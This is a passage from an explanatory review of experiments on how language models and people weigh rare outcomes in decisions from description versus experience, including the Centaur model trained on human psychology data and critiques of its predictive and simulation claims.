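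The models fell into two clusters. The reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. For the conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. These models also changed their answers when Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the options or turned gains into losses. Neither cluster chose much like people did. The highest correlation between a leading commercial model's choices and the human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku.

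Switching from stated odds to histories of outcomes changed the conversational models' choices a great deal, but the leading reasoning models' choices only moderately. Among smaller open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, even most of the reasoning models' choices changed substantially.

Mathematical training seems to account for much of the split. Ge and colleagues compared open models that differ mainly in their later training, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical version. One fitted parameter measures how consistently a model picks the option it values more, from 0.01 (close to tossing a coin) to a cap of 1,000. For stated losses, the parameter was 0.01 in the ordinary version and 403 in the mathematical one. It was only 0.82 when the mathematical version had to choose from histories, so skill with stated probabilities evidently didn't carry over to working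 them out from a list.

It is less clear what the mathematical training supplies. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct began its later training from a version already trained to reason, but still ended up among the conversational models. Perhaps what matters is whether a model does the calculation before it answers. Asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation made them no more rational than asking for one sentence, and often less so. This doesn't rule out the idea, because the prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation and the experiment didn't control which came first, so the calculation may have come too late to improve the choice.

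### Whether the shift goes in the human direction

In people, experience reduces the apparent weight of rare outcomes. A model's choices can differ greatly between the two formats without showing this pattern. Ge and colleagues fitted the 1992 weighting formula to the choices, with one exponent γ for both gains and losses. Small probabilities are overweighted when γ is below 1 and underweighted when it is above 1, so a shift in the human direction would raise γ. They fitted the choices in two ways, with different assumptions about losses and consistency. The last column shows the weight their preferred fit gives to a 10% chance.

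| Chooser | γ, preferred fit: stated → history | γ, alternative fit: stated → history | Implied weight of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 → 0.92 | 0.13 → 0.83 | 0.147 → 0.117 |
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.81 → 0.99 | 1.16 → 0.94 | 0.142 → 0.102 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.142 → 0.100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.84 → 0.99 | 0.83 → 1.24 | 0.135 → 0.102 |
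| Claude Haiku 4.5 (conversational) | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.83 → 2.10 | 0.144 → 0.104 |
| DeepSeek-Chat (conversational) | 0.82 → 0.72 | 0.84 → 2.51 | 0.140 → 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (conversational) | 0.89 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.67 | 0.123 → 0.140 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 2.17 → 0.74 | 1.30 → 0.64 | 0.007 → 0.159 |

In the preferred fit, γ rises for people, all three reasoning models and Claude Haiku. It falls for the other three conversational models, so histories increased the apparent weight of a rare outcome in their choices, the opposite of the human gap. The alternative fit reverses the direction for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. In both fits, γ changes in the same direction as it does for people in DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku, and in the opposite direction in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

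Even these directions are uncertain. Ge and colleagues warn that the parameters are poorly identifiable, meaning that different combinations of values can explain the same choices. For GPT-5.1, the preferred fit to stated odds combines a γ of 0.81 with an exponent of 0.87 on the payoffs, while the alternative combines 1.16 with 1.33. In all three pairs of gains, both combinations predict the option with the higher expected value, which is also what a chooser who distorted neither odds nor payoffs would pick. The same answers therefore fit overweighting, underweighting and accurate weighting. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1's γ, 1.14 to 1.22, excludes the preferred estimate.

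For people, the interval for γ with stated odds runs from 0.01 to 2.21, which is too wide to establish that γ rose. Their choices did move closer to expected value when they saw histories, whereas in the 2004 study samplers chose the option with the higher expected value less often than readers did (41% against 51%, averaged over the six problems). The gambles differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to treat reading a history as equivalent to sampling. Every leading commercial model became more human-like with histories, but for the reasoning models this was probably because people's choices had moved toward theirs.

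### What a printed history removes

In the sampling paradigm, a person has to decide which button to try, remember what it paid and judge when they have seen enough. Much of the human gap arises at these stages. A printed history removes all three tasks, because both options come with equally long records, every outcome stays visible, and the experimenter has already chosen the number of draws.

The histories are still subject to sampling error. If the true chance of a 7 is 10%, a history of 20 payoffs has a 12% chance of containing no 7. In the first pair, the expected values are 33 and 32.64, and the worse option has the higher average in about 46% of 20-payoff histories if the two records are independent. A model could therefore calculate perfectly and still choose differently when given a history than when given the stated odds.

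Models and people also differ in how they search. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested search separately from the final judgement in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Players had to find which of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, while the others showed red half the time. They made 2 to 15 free draws and then named a button. Several models matched or beat people at inferring the right button from the evidence they had collected, provided they could reason at length first. But every model was worse than people at choosing which button to draw from. The game fixed the number of draws and had no rare payoffs, so it can't show when a model would stop drawing or whether it would underweight a rare event.

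### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have replaced those in both gambling experiments, and neither experiment appears to have been replicated on models released in 2026. Related experiments suggest that language models do not generally choose whichever option won last. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on a task in which the better of two options changed over time. The models almost always repeated a choice that had just won, but were much less likely to switch after a loss. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek switched after only 3% to 9% of losses under the strictest settings. Next-word prediction is therefore an incomplete explanation for the recency that Horowitz and Plonsky found, since these models also learned to predict text.

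The closest evidence from late 2026 is about choices between tools rather than gambles. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, a log of at least 180 runs for each of two tools. One tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the other in 50% to 70%. When the better tool had just failed by chance and the prompt contained an irrelevant note, the models chose the worse tool for the next run 0.4% of the time. When the note was instead a lesson the same model had written about the failure, they chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time.

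A single recent failure had almost no effect until a model turned it into written advice. But the log summarised each tool's success rate, so it was closer to a description than to a sequence of experiences. The tools also differed only in how often they worked, so the models never had to weigh a frequent small gain against a rare large loss.

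## Centaur: a language model trained on human choices

Centaur is the largest attempt so far to train a language model on records of what people did in psychology experiments. Its training data include decisions that thousands of people made from description and from experience. It predicts both kinds of choice better than the specialised models its makers compared it with, but nobody appears to have checked whether its own choices show the gap.

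### The 2023 precursor

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, used LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, without changing it. They gave it the text of each choice problem and fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from the numbers its final layer produced. If the regression predicts well, the model's representation of the problem contains the information needed to predict what people choose.

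They did this for two data sets. For description, they used choices13k, a collection of more than a million choices between stated gambles. For experience, they used the horizon task, in which 60 people chose repeatedly between two slot machines. That task is closer to the feedback paradigm than to the sampling paradigm, and its payoffs vary around an average instead of including a rare outcome. Since the two data sets used different options, comparing them can't reveal a description–experience gap.

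The measure of success was the negative log-likelihood. For each response, take the probability *p* that the model gave to what the person actually did, and average over all *T* responses:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect predictor and 0.693 for tossing a coin between two options. On the horizon task, Binz and Schulz's totals work out to 0.69 per choice for unmodified LLaMA, 0.43 for a specialised psychological model and 0.39 for the regression. On choices13k, the regression's total was about 3% lower than that of the best specialised model they tried.

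They then fitted one regression to both sets and applied it to a task outside those sets, from Garcia and colleagues. Each choice was between an option with a stated chance of winning and one with a list of past outcomes. People's choices depended mostly on the described option. LLaMA gave both options equal weight, but the regression reproduced the human pattern and scored 0.52 per choice, compared with 0.73 for LLaMA.

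This is good evidence that the method can generalise, but the human pattern it reproduced is not the description–experience gap. Someone who ignores the learned option treats it the same whether it has won 10% or 90% of the time, probably as if its chance were somewhere in between. They would therefore act as if a 10% chance of winning were better than it is, which is the opposite of underweighting a rare win.

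### Building Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Centaur on far more data. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains text transcripts from 160 experiments, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, and every response.

They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, which means training an existing model further on new data. They kept the original parameters fixed and added small trainable matrices, called adapters, to its layers:

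$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

Here *X* is the input to a layer, *W* holds the original weights, *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the new adapter matrices, and α scales their effect. The adapters amount to 0.15% of the model's parameters. Training took about five days and adjusted the adapters to improve the model's predictions of human responses only, not of the instructions or outcomes.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%, so the main test used new people in familiar experiments. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for a collection of specialised models, and it beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat Llama in several experiments outside Psych-101, including one on logical reasoning, but none of those experiments tested the description–experience gap.

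### Description and experience in Psych-101

Both kinds of decision come from the data used in the 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues. Wulff is also one of Centaur's authors. The figures and quotations are from the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

| | Description | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1 | 79 |
| People | 1,981 | 3,942 |
| Recorded choices | 28,153 | 1,015,249 |
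| Choices per person | 14 | 258 |
| A line from the transcript | "Lottery H offers 3.0 points with 100.0% probability." | "You press K and observe 4.0 points." |

Decisions from experience make up almost half the experiments in Psych-101 and nearly a tenth of its choices. But most of those million choices are free draws, which the transcripts mark with the same double angle brackets as final choices. The meta-analysis has 45,239 decisions from experience, so there are about 22 recorded responses per decision. This matches the median of 20 draws plus one key press to stop and another to choose.

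This matters for the average score because draws are often easy to predict. In the supplement's example, one person pressed K a dozen times, switched to D for a long run, then went back to K. Guessing that the person would press the same button as last time would get all but two of about 30 draws right, without any information about the payoffs.

*Centaur* (2024), the preprint of the Nature paper, lists the scores on held-out participants. Each percentage is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the choices people made.

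| Task | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions from description | 0.534 (59%) | 0.757 (47%) | 0.612 (54%) |
| Decisions from experience | 0.369 (69%) | 0.434 (65%) | 0.540 (58%) |
| Learned option against described option | 0.454 (64%) | 0.698 (50%) | none |

These results don't show that Centaur understands choices from experience better than choices from description. If only one response in 22 is a final choice, improving from chance to perfect prediction on those choices would lower the average by 0.693/22, or about 0.03. Centaur's lead is 0.07 over Llama and 0.17 over the specialised model. Unless those two models predict final choices worse than chance, more than half of each lead must come from predicting which button people try next and when they stop. Those predictions are still relevant because small samples cause much of the human gap, but the average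 can't show how Centaur treats a rare outcome in the final choice.

### The models Centaur beat

For decisions from description, the specialised model is a simplified prospect theory. It replaces the curved weighting function with a straight line:

$$\pi(p) = A + Bp, \qquad 0 < A < 1, \quad 0 < B < 1$$

The line can overweight small probabilities. With *A* = 0.1 and *B* = 0.8, for instance, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.18. But the line can't get steeper near certainty, as the 1992 curve for gains does. On that curve, going from 80% to 100% adds 0.39 to the weight, while going from 40% to 60% adds 0.10. On a straight line, the two steps add the same amount. Beating this model therefore doesn't show that Centaur would beat the usual form of prospect theory.

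The comparison is also uneven because Binz and colleagues fitted the specialised model with one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur receives each person's earlier choices as input, so its predictions can reflect that person's tendency to gamble. When they made Centaur predict each response in choices13k separately, without this context, its advantage disappeared and it only matched the specialised model. Much of its lead on described gambles may therefore come from adapting to individual habits rather than from a better account of how people weight probabilities.

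For decisions from experience, the specialised model is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner learning rule. It keeps a running value *V* for each button and moves it part of the way toward each new outcome *r*:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

The learning rate α can differ between outcomes that are better and worse than expected. The probability of pressing a button then depends on its value, on whether the person pressed it last, and on how often they have pressed it before:

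$$P(\text{button } i) \propto \exp(aV_i + bS_i + cI_i)$$

Because recent outcomes count most in *V*, the rule can underweight a rare outcome that hasn't appeared lately. But it suits the feedback paradigm better than free sampling. Someone drawing for free has little reason to keep pressing the button that pays more, and the rule has no term for the decision to stop sampling. This makes it a weak baseline for a test in which most responses are draws.

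The last row of the score table is the task that Binz and Schulz used to test generalisation in 2023. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a study of smaller Centaur-style models, reproduces the task's instructions. People first learn about pairs of options by choosing and seeing the results, with every outcome a gain or loss of one point. They then choose between those options and described ones, and finally estimate each option's chance of winning. Centaur predicts these choices much better than Llama, which does no better than chance. However, the task is now part of Psych-101, so this result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the earlier one. The task also has no rare large payoff like the payoff of 32 in the 2004 study.

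### Predicting a choice and producing the gap

All these scores measure how well Centaur predicts a real person's next response after reading what that person has done so far. The person has already decided how many times to draw and from which button. To produce the gap, Centaur would have to sample the options itself, stop, and choose. Those choices would also have to differ from the ones it makes between the same options when it reads the odds.

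Running a model on its own earlier responses in this way is called open-loop simulation. Binz and colleagues call it a much stronger test than prediction, and applied it to three tasks:

- In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. It also explored the less familiar option about as much as people did.
- In the two-step task, players choose a spaceship that usually flies to one of two planets, and then choose an alien to trade with. Some people plan using the spaceships' usual routes, some repeat whatever paid off, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated players showed the same range.
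- In a social prediction game, players predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%, and people in the original study also did worse on the artificial ones.

Binz told The New York Times (2025) that the last result means the model "has picked up on some kind of things that are important for human cognition". But none of the three tasks compares stated odds with sampled outcomes, so they don't test the description–experience gap.

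Nobody seems to have published a simulation of the gap with Centaur since. The nearest work is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), which used Centaur in place of participants to study how people choose between options with several numerical features. According to the paper, the simulations were probably useful because the task resembled one in the training data, people received no feedback, and each trial was independent of the others. The last two conditions don't hold in sampling, because every draw reveals an outcome and can affect the next draw.

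Running Centaur on the six gambles from the 2004 study would be a weak test, because its training data may include some of them. The supplement's example of a description transcript contains Problems 1, 2 and 3 of that study, and the payoffs in the experience example match Problems 1 and 2. Centaur could have learned that people usually take the sure 3 when they read about Problem 1 and usually take the gamble when they sample it. It would then show a gap on that problem without any general tendency to treat rare outcomes differently. Holding out 10% of the participants doesn't prevent this, since the other 90% faced the same problems. Binz and colleagues found no sign of memorised text, but they were checking what Llama had learned before it was trained on Psych-101.

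A better test would use new payoffs and probabilities, let Centaur decide when to stop drawing, and record the samples. If Centaur drew from each button 100 times, while people draw ten times, it might show no gap even if it treated the observed outcomes just as people do. If it stopped after three draws, it might show a large gap that has little to do with how it weights rare outcomes.

### Simulations that went wrong

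A model that predicts people's choices well may not simulate them realistically, even on tasks in its training data. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why with a task in which one option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap halfway through. A rule that usually repeats the last choice predicts an adaptable player well, because such a player rarely switches. But when the rule plays by itself, it tends to stay with the formerly better option long after the swap.

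Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted the simulated players' choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, its shift to the newly better option was weak and varied widely between runs. In some runs it never switched, and in others it stayed near an even split between the options. Llama adapted more. Because a learning rule generated the players' choices, this part of the study doesn't compare Centaur directly with people.

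In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did. But when Centaur made its own choices, it didn't explore more with more choices left, and it didn't improve over the game as people did. This partly conflicts with the success that Binz and colleagues report on the same task. The difference may arise because Binz and colleagues compared total points and an overall measure of exploration, and a player can match people on both without adjusting to the number of choices left. In a card-sorting test outside Psych-101, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

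Binz gave Namazova and colleagues feedback on how to run and evaluate Centaur, which makes a simple mistake in using it less likely. Their results count against using the model to simulate decisions from experience, where one unusual draw changes everything it reads afterwards. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic, describing data generated by Centaur as often hard to tell from human behaviour, but it acknowledges a continuing debate about how well such models handle new kinds of experiment.

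### Removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relies on the instructions at all. They took four tasks on which it had done especially well and altered the text in three ways. One version had no instructions, another had a false instruction to always answer J, and the third had only the sequence of responses, without any description of what people had seen.

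Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two of the four when it saw only the responses. It did best with the original text in every case, so it makes some use of the context. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The false instruction is weak evidence for this, because Centaur was trained to predict people, not to obey commands. If the transcript shows someone pressing other keys, the best prediction is that they will keep doing so, whatever the instruction. The results with bare sequences are more worrying. The sequences contain no information about the task, yet Centaur sometimes used them to outperform a model designed for it.

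None of the four tasks was a decision from description or used the sampling paradigm. But the long runs of draws in the sampling transcripts are the kind of cue that Liu and Ding describe. Researchers could test whether Centaur relies on these runs by deleting the payoffs from the transcripts and measuring how much its score drops, separately for draws and final choices.

### Whether prediction explains anything

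Even if Centaur produced the gap on new gambles, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) would deny that it explained the gap. In *Not Even Wrong*, they praise Psych-101 and how easily Centaur can be applied to new experiments, but argue that a theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms and rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the training data. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial agent's moves doesn't answer this objection, because it shows what Centaur learned from human data, not what it could have learned from other data.

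The explanations of the gap (small samples, recency and a search for patterns) also make predictions that could turn out false, such as predictions about the effect of fixing the number of draws. Centaur could imitate the results of all three without showing which one operates in people. Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment has already shown that similar average choices can result from different ways of learning.

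Orr and colleagues also point out that nobody has given people the text version of these experiments. The format could make a large difference in decisions from experience, since people reading a transcript wouldn't need to remember earlier draws.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the two-step task without training them on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, so a close fit to human behaviour doesn't require training on human choices or a humanlike mechanism.

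Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step, and they give an example of how a good predictor could help. In an experiment on choosing between products with expert ratings, they asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe people's strategies, and turned one of its answers into a formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not, and revised the formula to account for them. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the formula improved from 181.7 to 71.7, about level with Centaur's 72.5. Unlike Centaur, it was also simple enough to interpret. Researchers could use the same procedure to look for regularities in how people sample and choose that current theories of the gap miss, but nobody appears to have tried it.
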